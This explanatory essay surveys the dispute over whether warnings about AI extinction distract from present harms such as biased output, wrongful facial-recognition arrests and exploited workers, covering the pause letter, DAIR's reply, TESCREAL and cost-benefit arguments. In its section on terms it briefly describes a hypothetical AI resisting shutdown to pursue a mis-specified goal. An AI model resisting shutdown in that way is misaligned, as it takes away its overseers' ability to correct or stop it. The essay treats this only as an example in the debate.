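# Does talk of AI extinction risk distract from the harms AI does now?

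## The two ways of describing AI's dangers and how they came into conflict

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad kinds. One concerns harm that AI systems, and the companies that build and sell them, already cause, such as biased output, exploited workers, copied artwork, and enormous quantities of synthetic text and images. The other concerns what far more capable systems might do, including killing everyone on Earth. Since 2023, some researchers who work on present harms have argued that talk of these future dangers is itself harmful because it draws attention, money and regulation away from people whom AI is hurting today.

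Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the distraction argument and count it among the three most popular objections to the idea that AI could end humanity. People have mostly made it in blog posts, interviews and newspaper columns, and the seven authors found hardly any scholarly work that developed such objections rigorously. (One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risk and which plays a large part in the history below.)

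### The terms

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Philosophers also use the term for an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an irreversible dystopia. In the debate over AI, people mostly mean extinction. The usual example is a system that pursues a goal its makers failed to specify properly. It resists when they try to switch it off, because it cannot reach its goal while off, and it is clever enough to stop them.

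Extreme risk is a broader term that covers both existential risk and catastrophes just short of it, such as a pandemic that a small group starts using a pathogen an AI system helped them design.

A present harm is damage that AI systems, or the firms behind them, already do to identifiable people or institutions. DAIR (2023), the research institute of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, gives the example of a worker who develops post-traumatic stress from screening a text generator's output.

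Much of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from text to predict a piece of text (a character, a word or a string of them) from the text around it. What counts as large has changed quickly. BERT, a model from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes.

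The two kinds of warning come from two research communities. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and present harm, and one of its main gatherings is the annual Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. AI safety focuses on reliability, control and extreme risk, and many of its members came to the subject through books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The division between the communities is less clear than their dispute suggests, as some of the signatures below show.

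### Why "present against long-term" is a poor label

Writers on both sides often describe the dispute as one between present and long-term risks, but this misstates the timing of both kinds of risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. He used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and contrasted them with risks that are "immediate" and "tangible".

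Some people who fear extinction think it could happen soon. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance over the next ten years above 10 per cent, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. They may be badly wrong, but they are worried about people alive today rather than distant descendants.

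Present harms can last for generations. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described what they called "value-lock". As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and updated their articles on earlier ones. A model trained on the older text keeps the older account, and Bender and her colleagues doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. They also asked whether the people of the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, should suffer the environmental damage from ever larger English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language of the islands. Harm of that sort will continue for decades after the date that Coxon fears.

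The labels "present" and "long-term" combine three different contrasts. A danger can be near or far in time. It can be certain, meaning that somebody has already recorded it, or uncertain. It can be total, or limited enough that people survive to repair the damage and learn from it. Actual dangers mix these properties in ways the two labels cannot express.

| Danger | Near or far? | Certain or uncertain? | Limited or total? |
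|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma among workers who screen AI output | Now | Recorded | Limited |
| Old prejudices that language models carry forward | From now on, for as long as the models stay in use | Bias in the models recorded, later effects uncertain | Limited, though widespread |
| A pandemic that someone starts with AI's help | Perhaps soon | Uncertain | Very large, short of total |
| Extinction after humans lose control of AI | Within a decade for some, never for others | Uncertain | Total |

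An argument based on one of these columns does not carry over to another. Someone who wants today's harms dealt with first may mean only that those harms are certain, and a forecast of extinction by 2030 does not address that. Someone who puts extinction first may be relying entirely on its scale, and that argument does not require extinction to be near or likely. In much of the quarrel, people have answered an argument based on one column with an argument based on another.

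### From "Stochastic Parrots" to Bletchley

In March 2021, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Timnit Gebru and other colleagues. A "stochastic parrot" is a language model, which they argued strings words together by probability without understanding them. They asked how big such models should get. Training them takes energy and money, they wrote, and the people harmed by the environmental effects are seldom the ones who benefit. Text from the web also overrepresents some groups. For example, GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. They also objected that researchers were putting their effort into beating language tests with systems that did not understand language. They wanted developers to weigh the environmental harm and expense first, collect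 no more data than they could document, and pursue research that did not depend on making models bigger.

Two years later the audience was far larger. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its successor model GPT-4 was new when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 on the institute's page but became public on 28 March. The Future of Life Institute (2023) said that someone had shared the text before the embargo ended, and that pranksters, or people with worse motives, had added false names to the list of signatories.

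The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research.

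More than 1,100 people had signed the petition by the first evening, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the philosophers Seth Lazar and Huw Price. Some ran AI companies, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). The count later passed 31,000.

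The letter contained both kinds of warning. It asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and take over all the jobs, and whether we should build nonhuman minds that might replace us. To support the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks, it cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "Stochastic Parrots" in the same footnote. "Stochastic Parrots" was an odd choice, because it denied that language models understand anything. Its authors replied through DAIR on 31 March, three days after the letter's release, that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and ignored the harm it was already doing.

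In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, answered that the risks worth attention were "real and here now". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

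The statement contains no explanation of how extinction would come about and no proposal for preventing it. The organisers deliberately kept it short so that people with different views could sign and see how many others shared their concern. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 names on the first day. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose laboratories were among those that signatories of the pause letter had asked to stop. The three laboratory heads' signatures did more than anything in the wording to feed the suspicion that the warning served the industry. But the list also included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the Taiwanese minister Audrey Tang, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who has since argued that existential risk can also build up from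 many smaller harms.

Critics replied within hours. Bender compared the signatories to a villain from *Scooby-Doo* who frightens people with a monster to keep them away from what he is really doing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued more calmly that the greatest risks of a technology have usually come from the people who control it. Lazar had signed the pause letter two months earlier, so evidently a person could want the laboratories to stop and still think extinction was the wrong reason.

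In late June the editors of the journal *Nature* ran an editorial under a headline telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors complained that doomsday talk encourages nations to race one another, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that it lets a small circle of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what to do. Price, the other philosopher from the pause letter, objected that the editors had no body of expertise to justify such confidence. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) called the polarisation itself "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

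By autumn the dispute had reached governments. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited about 150 representatives of states, companies, universities and civil society to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 civil society organisations protested in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and focused on speculative risks. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group organised the letter, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023).

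The governments then reached a more mixed agreement than either camp described. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important". They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but did not use the word "extinction". Their programme of joint work covered only those models, so the protesters had a point about where the effort would go. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, but the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records their view that work on one kind of risk did not exclude work on the other.

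The dispute resumed at full strength in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, when Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) repeated the complaint of 2023. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* lamented that only two opinions were now being heard: that AI has a good chance of killing us all, and that such warnings are marketing.

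### Where the sides part

There are in fact three positions. Some hold the distraction argument. Some hold that extreme risk deserves attention now, whatever else does. Others take what can be called the complementary view, that present harms and extreme risks share causes and remedies, so that work on either helps with both. Once each has its best case, the disagreement comes down to these points:

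1. How large the present harms are.
2. How well supported the extreme risk is.
3. Whether talk of existential risk reduces the public attention that present harms receive.
4. Whether money, research and law have moved from present harms to extreme risk.
5. Whether warnings of extinction serve the AI companies.
6. Whether the remedies for the two kinds of danger conflict.
7. How anyone could compare the two priorities, when the evidence for one is a record of injuries and the case for the other rests on an uncertain probability of an immense loss.

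## The critique made by Bender, Gebru and their colleagues

DAIR's short reply to the pause letter, published three days after it, contains nearly every argument that critics of existential-risk talk have made since. Bender's University of Washington page lists its authors as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked together on "Stochastic Parrots".

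### The statement of 31 March 2023

The four supported the letter's call for watermarks and other ways of telling synthetic media from real media, and pointed out that they had proposed the same thing in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide how AI develops. But they complained that the letter buried these ideas under warnings about "powerful digital minds" that nobody had built, and ignored three harms already under way.

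Bender, Gebru and their colleagues named three harms. The first was the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to make products that profit a handful of firms. The second was the explosion of synthetic media. Models trained on web text repeat the prejudices in it, so their output reproduces existing oppression. That output also endangers the information ecosystem, meaning the sources and channels from which people learn what is true, such as news, search and reference works. The third was the concentration of economic, political or military power in few hands, which they said makes social inequality worse.

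Bender, Gebru and their colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. The letter raised the question of propaganda and proposed watermarks as a remedy for synthetic media. But the criticism is right about labour and data, because none of the letter's proposals would have raised data workers' pay or given artists a say over the use of their pictures.

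Gebru and her co-authors blamed the omission on longtermism, the moral view that benefiting people of the far future is a key priority of our time. They associated the Future of Life Institute with a hope that humans will become enhanced "posthumans", settle space and create trillions of digital people. Anyone who counts those trillions may conclude that a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs almost any injustice people suffer now. They saw a small example of the resulting failure to see present harm in a footnote to the letter, which listed eugenics as only "potentially catastrophic". They noted that eugenics has been doing harm since the nineteenth century.

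The charge of longtermism fits some people who warn about extinction, but not those who, like Jacob Coxon, fear it within a few years. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues did not claim that everyone who signed the letter was a longtermist, and they were dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed it.

They also objected to the letter's language. Talk of "digital minds" makes people think a sentient being is behind the text, so they trust the output more than they should and blame the machine when something goes wrong. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Bender has since added that companies design chatbots to encourage this mistake. In a November 2026 interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA*, she mentioned chatbots that call themselves "I" and the row of dots that appears while a program computes its answer,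 as if a friend were typing.

Bender, Gebru and their colleagues also wanted decisions about AI to include immigrants who face "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatised by screening model output, artists whose work companies have taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. They did not want to leave these decisions to academics, most of whom, they said, depend on Silicon Valley's money and were enjoying an "AI summer", a period of plentiful funding.

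Based on this critique, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues called for regulation that would require companies to make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, disclose their training data and model architectures, and document both. They also wanted companies held accountable for what their products put out, and rules against exploitative labour practices. They rejected the letter's suggestion that society needs time to "adapt" to AI, because it treats the technology's course as fixed and lets people choose only the speed. They argued that companies chose this course for profit and that lawmakers can make them change it.

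### How exaggeration is supposed to do harm

Bender developed the argument with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR. Their essay "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype" appeared in *Scientific American* in August 2023, and the magazine printed a revised version the following February as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". The essay lists more harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and scheduling software that helps employers underpay their staff. It also gives an account of how imaginary dangers get into policy.

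Bender and Hanna trace the problem to research from company laboratories and industry-funded university groups. They called much of it "junk science" because outsiders cannot reproduce it and its tests do not measure what the researchers say they measure. One of their examples is a paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4. Another is OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, which nobody outside the company could check because OpenAI would not describe the data. In their account, people who fear extinction then cite such papers, and politicians respond to the fear. Bender and Hanna asked policymakers to rely instead on peer-reviewed work about what automated systems do to people, such as poor families who lose control over their lives when an agency hands its decisions to software.

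Bender and Hanna were right that an outsider cannot test a claim about how a model handles unseen problems without seeing its training data. But they also wrote that language models have no understanding of text and no ability to reason, and compared them to a giant Magic 8 Ball, the toy that answers any question with a stock phrase. OpenAI's refusal to share its data is not evidence for that view, because it leaves the question open.

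Bender and Hanna (2025), in *The AI Con*, open with a meeting at the United States Capitol in late 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer asked a room of researchers, executives and campaigners for their "p(doom)", the probability that machines will kill everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna regard such numbers as fantasy presented as mathematics, and they contrast them with two arrests in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters. Software had searched 49 million photographs and matched his driving licence to video of another man stealing. The detectives admitted the mistake only when Williams held the picture beside his face. Three years later, police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours over a stolen car. She was eight months pregnant, and the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Both Williams and Woodruff are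 Black, as are most of the people whom facial recognition is known to have wrongly identified. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people from noticing harms like these.

The book's more unusual claim is that "AI" is a marketing term. Salespeople apply it to software that helps set bail, software that sorts photographs, film recommendations, automatic translation and chatbots. These have little in common, but sharing a name gives each some of the others' prestige, and someone impressed by a fluent chatbot may accept a program that decides who gets welfare. Bender and Hanna would rather speak of "automation" and ask what a system automates. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to the 1955 funding proposal in which the term first appeared. The proposal needed a label that would hold together a mixed set of research projects and appeal to a sponsor.

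This matters to the dispute about extinction because it treats exaggeration as a cause of harm. Bender and Hanna describe a pattern in which someone oversells a system, other people rely on it, and somebody gets hurt. In May 2023, for example, a lecturer at Texas A&M University pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. The reply was yes, he believed it, and some of his students temporarily lost their diplomas. If warnings about all-powerful machines encourage that sort of trust, they contribute to present harms as well as taking up space in the newspapers.

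The cases are good evidence that overselling AI hurts people, but weaker evidence against talk of extinction. Nothing suggests that such talk led the lecturer to trust ChatGPT, and Detroit police arrested Williams three years before the pause letter. Ordinary sales talk or carelessness is enough to explain both cases. The authors accept that some machine learning is worthwhile, such as spell-checkers and programs that help radiologists decide which parts of a scan to examine closely.

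Bender and Hanna divide the people they oppose into "boosters", who promise that AI will solve our problems, and "doomers", who fear that it will kill us. Bender told El Español that both groups tell the same story, in which an all-powerful machine is inevitable and close. Coverage that offers only those two positions leaves out the possibility that no such machine is coming. Bender and Hanna also criticize doomers over the climate. In a passage from their book quoted by the design magazine Eye, they argue that people worried about humanity's future should be campaigning to cut carbon emissions, but say they see a rush to build bigger models that use more energy instead.

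They also direct this criticism at people who aren't selling AI. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast (2026), targets Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of big companies who had held a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. So their case cannot rest entirely on the suspicion that the warnings are good for business, though they suspect that too.

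### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that matches or beats humans at most mental work. Their answer, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, was a group of overlapping beliefs for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds
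- Extropianism, an optimistic branch of transhumanism from the late twentieth century
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will overtake ours and transform the world
- cosmism, the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe
- Rationalism, here an online movement devoted to better reasoning
- Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time its members give
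- longtermism

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind these beliefs to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of that movement remain widespread among people working towards AGI. They also argue that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them avoid accountability.

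The theory offers an explanation for why people who fear AI keep building it. In the beliefs Gebru and Torres describe, as in some religions, the future holds either utopia or apocalypse. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the threat of apocalypse gives believers a reason to reach superintelligence first. Gebru told the journalist Gil Durán that the "coded message" is that utopia will follow if the right people control the machine, and apocalypse if they do not (Duran 2026, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*). She also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than about climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, and AI could.

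A belief's origins cannot show that it is false. If a eugenicist had been the first to warn of an asteroid, astronomers would still have to look for it. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, doubts that the label is informative about the loosely connected people it covers. It is certainly not very informative about Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, whose warnings about the technology have to be judged on their merits. The history matters more when someone claims to speak for all of humanity, because it is then fair to ask whose lives they have in mind.

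Gebru and Torres make another argument that does not depend on the history of anyone's ideas. Engineers test whether a product is safe for its intended uses. A system meant to do anything has no defined uses, so nobody can build it safely, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a well-defined scope instead. Many people who fear extinction from AI would accept this reasoning, and some would accept the advice.

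### Four claims that can stand or fall separately

Critics usually present all this as a single argument. It contains four claims:

1. **Attention:** talk of existential risk diverts attention, money and regulation from present harms.
2. **Capability:** such talk exaggerates what AI systems can do or soon will.
3. **Agency:** it treats the machine as the one who acts, and so takes responsibility off the people who build and use it.
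4. **Voice:** it lets the wrong people set the agenda, and shuts out those whom AI affects most.

The claim about capability is the most open to challenge. *The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, and a hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, argues that its description of what AI can do would have fit the systems of 2020. The evidence on capability is covered later, but the question here is how much of the critique would still hold if language models proved far more capable than Bender believes.

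Most of Bender's claim about capability would fail. She could still say that a model does not understand the text it produces, but warnings of extinction do not depend on whether it does. Her list of technologies sold as AI includes programs that calculate good chess moves, and such a program can beat a person whether or not it understands chess. Part of her point about the word "AI" would still hold, because a highly capable language model would not make a welfare-scoring program any more reliable.

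Whether newspapers and parliaments neglect present harms does not depend on how powerful the models are. But calling talk of extinction a "distraction" also implies that it doesn't deserve the attention it gets. A fire alarm that empties a lecture hall diverts attention from the lecture, but people call it a distraction only if there is no fire. Similarly, if the danger of extinction were serious, diverting attention to it might be justified, at least in part. So the critics need to show either that attention has moved and the extreme risk is small, or that present harms are neglected more than even a serious risk would warrant.

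If AI systems became very capable, the critique's claim about agency, that responsibility lies with people and companies rather than machines, would hold up best. The more a system can do, the more its builders have to answer for when they release it. Bender told El Español that lawmakers should regulate companies' conduct through rules on privacy, fraud, disinformation, cybercrime and the environmental effects of data centres. She said people need protection from other people who use AI, not from a magical thinking machine. That list of rules would be too short for very capable systems. A company might have to contain a system that did things nobody there had asked for or foreseen. Regulators writing rules for containment would need to think about how the system behaves, though the legal duty would still fall on the company.

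The concern about voice would also remain, and might even grow stronger, because everyone has a greater stake in how companies use a more powerful technology. Bender returned to the subject in autumn 2026, when Coxon's resignation was in the headlines. She lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and said that countering the power of technology companies takes many kinds of expertise. Prospect similarly wrote that the coverage was credulous towards people inside the industry, whether they were hopeful or terrified, and that it either ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Gebru told Duran that journalists ask her how she knows that "magical machine gods" do not exist. She thinks they should put that question to the people who say they are building one.

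That complaint mixes technical questions with social ones. An engineer may know more than a linguist about how a new model behaves in tests, and that gap would matter more if the models were very capable. But building a model doesn't teach anyone whether society should accept the risk, who should bear it, or how a data centre affects the town next door. Reporters who ask only engineers about all of these are making the mistake Bender describes.

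### The argument in premises and conclusion

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally, with two premises, so that they could test it. The first premise is that discourse about existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, leads technology executives to dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads political leaders to aim legislation at possible future systems. The second is that if the discourse has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract follows logically, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

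They reject both for two reasons. First, investment in AI rose alongside talk of extinction, but that does not show that one caused the other. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry. Second, even if warnings of extinction did bring money into AI, that would not show that they displaced work on present harms, because some of the money could pay for that work.

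| Alleged effect | Did existential-risk talk cause it? | Would it displace work on present harms? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | No evidence that it did; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since investment can support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy and push self-regulation | More likely their existing wealth and power | It could, but companies resist regulation in many industries |
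| Companies frame debate around future risks | Little evidence that they consistently do so | It could, if they also played down current harms |
| Leaders legislate for future AI | Recent laws point the other way | In principle, if rules applied only to future capabilities |

Both gaps are real, and recent versions of the argument often have the first. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found it suspicious that executives warned of catastrophe just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Two months later, Bender and Hanna made a similar complaint about American politics in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026). They said that voters had rejected data centres and that leading Democrats had responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" campaigners. Both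 complaints depend on timing, which doesn't show what the executives or the Democrats would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Lennard has a reply to part of the objection. She argues that what the executives believe makes no difference, because talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid the subject of known harms. But a company that uses the topic as an excuse may already have wanted to avoid regulation. Her argument would be better supported by cases in which officials were about to act on a present harm and dropped it in favour of a future one.

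Swoboda and his co-authors concede more about displacement than their conclusion suggests. They allow that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction and that priorities can compete. For example, someone worried about current harm might spend a budget on removing bias and toxicity from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Competition is also more likely in some places than in others. Total public interest in AI can grow, but a Senate meeting has a fixed length, so the time Schumer's guests spent on their p(doom) left less time to discuss Robert Williams.

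Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter that Gebru and her colleagues attacked. His job is no reason to dismiss the paper's reasoning, which readers can check for themselves, but it is a reason to look at which version of the critique he and his co-authors answer. They say they are not aiming at "exegetic accuracy" and do not attribute the premises to anyone in particular. Their account of the argument draws on the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and a news report that quotes Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. They do not examine the March 2023 statement in detail.

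The reconstruction therefore omits the claim about agency, since none of the four effects concerns responsibility moving from builders to machines. It also reduces the claim about voice to a complaint about executives, which Swoboda and his co-authors answer by pointing out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. But Gebru and her colleagues had already objected to academics who depend on the industry's money. They were concerned about the exclusion of gig workers, artists and migrants, which adding more professors does not fix. The reconstruction also treats exclusion as a problem only if it leads to distraction, whereas Gebru and her colleagues thought that people who live with a technology's effects should have a say in any case.

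Both claims can stand without any measurement of attention. Lawmakers who picture AI as an independent actor could spend all their time on present harms and still write rules for the wrong target. One can check for this mistake by looking at who would have to obey the rules they propose. The pause letter does better on this test than its critics implied. It discussed digital minds, but the moratorium, audits and liability it called for would have fallen on the companies. It does worse on who gets a say, because it assigned the safety protocols to laboratories and independent experts and gave the people on DAIR's list no part in writing them.

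## The case for giving extreme risk attention now

People who want governments to deal with extreme risk now can appeal to a rule of ordinary safety work without showing that a catastrophe is likely. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may safely ignore it. Price stated this rule in an essay whose journal version appeared in May 2024. He noticed that everyone who writes about science knows the phrase "correlation is not causation", and that readers can hold them to it. He proposed the slogan "big bang, low bar" to serve the same purpose for risk.

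### Price's principle

Price borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. A criminal court makes the prosecution prove its case, and lets some guilty people go, in order to convict as few innocent people as possible. In both cases, the burden of proof falls on whoever risks making the worse mistake. Wrongly dismissing a danger from AI could kill eight billion people, so Price puts the heavier burden on those who want to dismiss it. They have to be extremely sure and allow for the chance that they are mistaken.

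His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather had made the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned his managers six months earlier that such a failure could kill people. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first. Then one NASA official said he was "appalled", another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and the managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

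Price concludes that warnings from experts are usually unwelcome, and that people with something to lose will attack whoever gives them. He thinks the editors of *Nature* made the mistake of attacking people who gave such a warning. In a June 2023 editorial, they compared talk of extinction to a magician's "sleight of hand" and called it fearmongering, although the scientists giving the warning included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the best-known researchers in the field. As a very rough limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species, Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Nobody at *Nature* could have known that the danger from AI was below that limit, and Price takes no side on how large it is.

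The comparison with *Challenger* has limits, and Price admits some of them. Boisjoly's team was worried about a part it had designed, whereas nobody has yet built the AI system that people fear, and leading scientists disagree about whether it would be dangerous. The burden-of-proof argument also assumes that false alarms do fairly little harm, as when a launch is postponed. But if Bender and Hanna are right that alarm about extinction keeps people from noticing wrongful arrests, a false alarm about AI hurts people too. That harm would have to be very large to outweigh even a small chance of eight billion deaths, but Price does not try to measure it.

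His principle is also a stronger objection to some critics than to others. *Nature* told readers in a headline to stop talking about doomsday, which is hard to defend unless doomsday is close to impossible. Critics who only want present harms dealt with first can rank the dangers without ignoring either.

### Do future generations have to count?

Gebru and her colleagues blamed the pause letter on longtermism, and critics still link fear of extinction to ideology. Benthall (2026) writes in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that worries about existential risk were "part of the motivating ideologies of many of the AI lab founders", and that the loss they have in mind seems to include every human life until the sun burns out.

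Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that democratic governments cannot use the longtermist argument, because many citizens do not think it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. They say the argument also "overshoots", because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it consistently might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation after a disaster.

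Shulman and Thornley instead use the method by which American agencies decide whether a safety measure is worth its price. They apply it to nuclear war, pandemics and AI together:

1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since fewer than 9 billion are alive, each person would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
2. They judge that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years would lower the risk of such an event by at least 0.1 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an average of 181,500 lives.
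3. Agencies value a life saved according to what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. At $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit arrives later than the bill, so they discount it by 7 per cent a year for ten years. That leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are alive today. Their share is $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

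The second step is the weakest, because Shulman and Thornley offer the figure of 0.1 points as a plausible judgement without deriving it. The package also contains very little AI policy. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, while most of the money goes to pandemic defences, which they say would be worth buying even if the worst we had to fear was another Covid-19. So the calculation shows that concern for living people can justify spending a lot on preventing catastrophes, but not that much of the money should go to AI.

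Someone who gives future generations no weight can still think that the deaths of billions of living people are worth preventing. This answers part of the criticism of people who worry about extinction.

Anyone can check Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic without sharing their motives. A suspicious reader might still see this as a more respectable argument for the old conclusion, and has some reason to, since they advise longtermists to campaign for cost-benefit analysis partly because it would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would. Other people have come to the worry for different reasons. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, warned of "irreversible change" and asked governments to regulate the most advanced models under international human rights law, according to Common Dreams.

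Leaving out future generations, however, removes one of the main reasons for caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive now, and points out that 170,000 of them die every day. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost all mental work, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. In his more elaborate models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, finds this position abhorrent.

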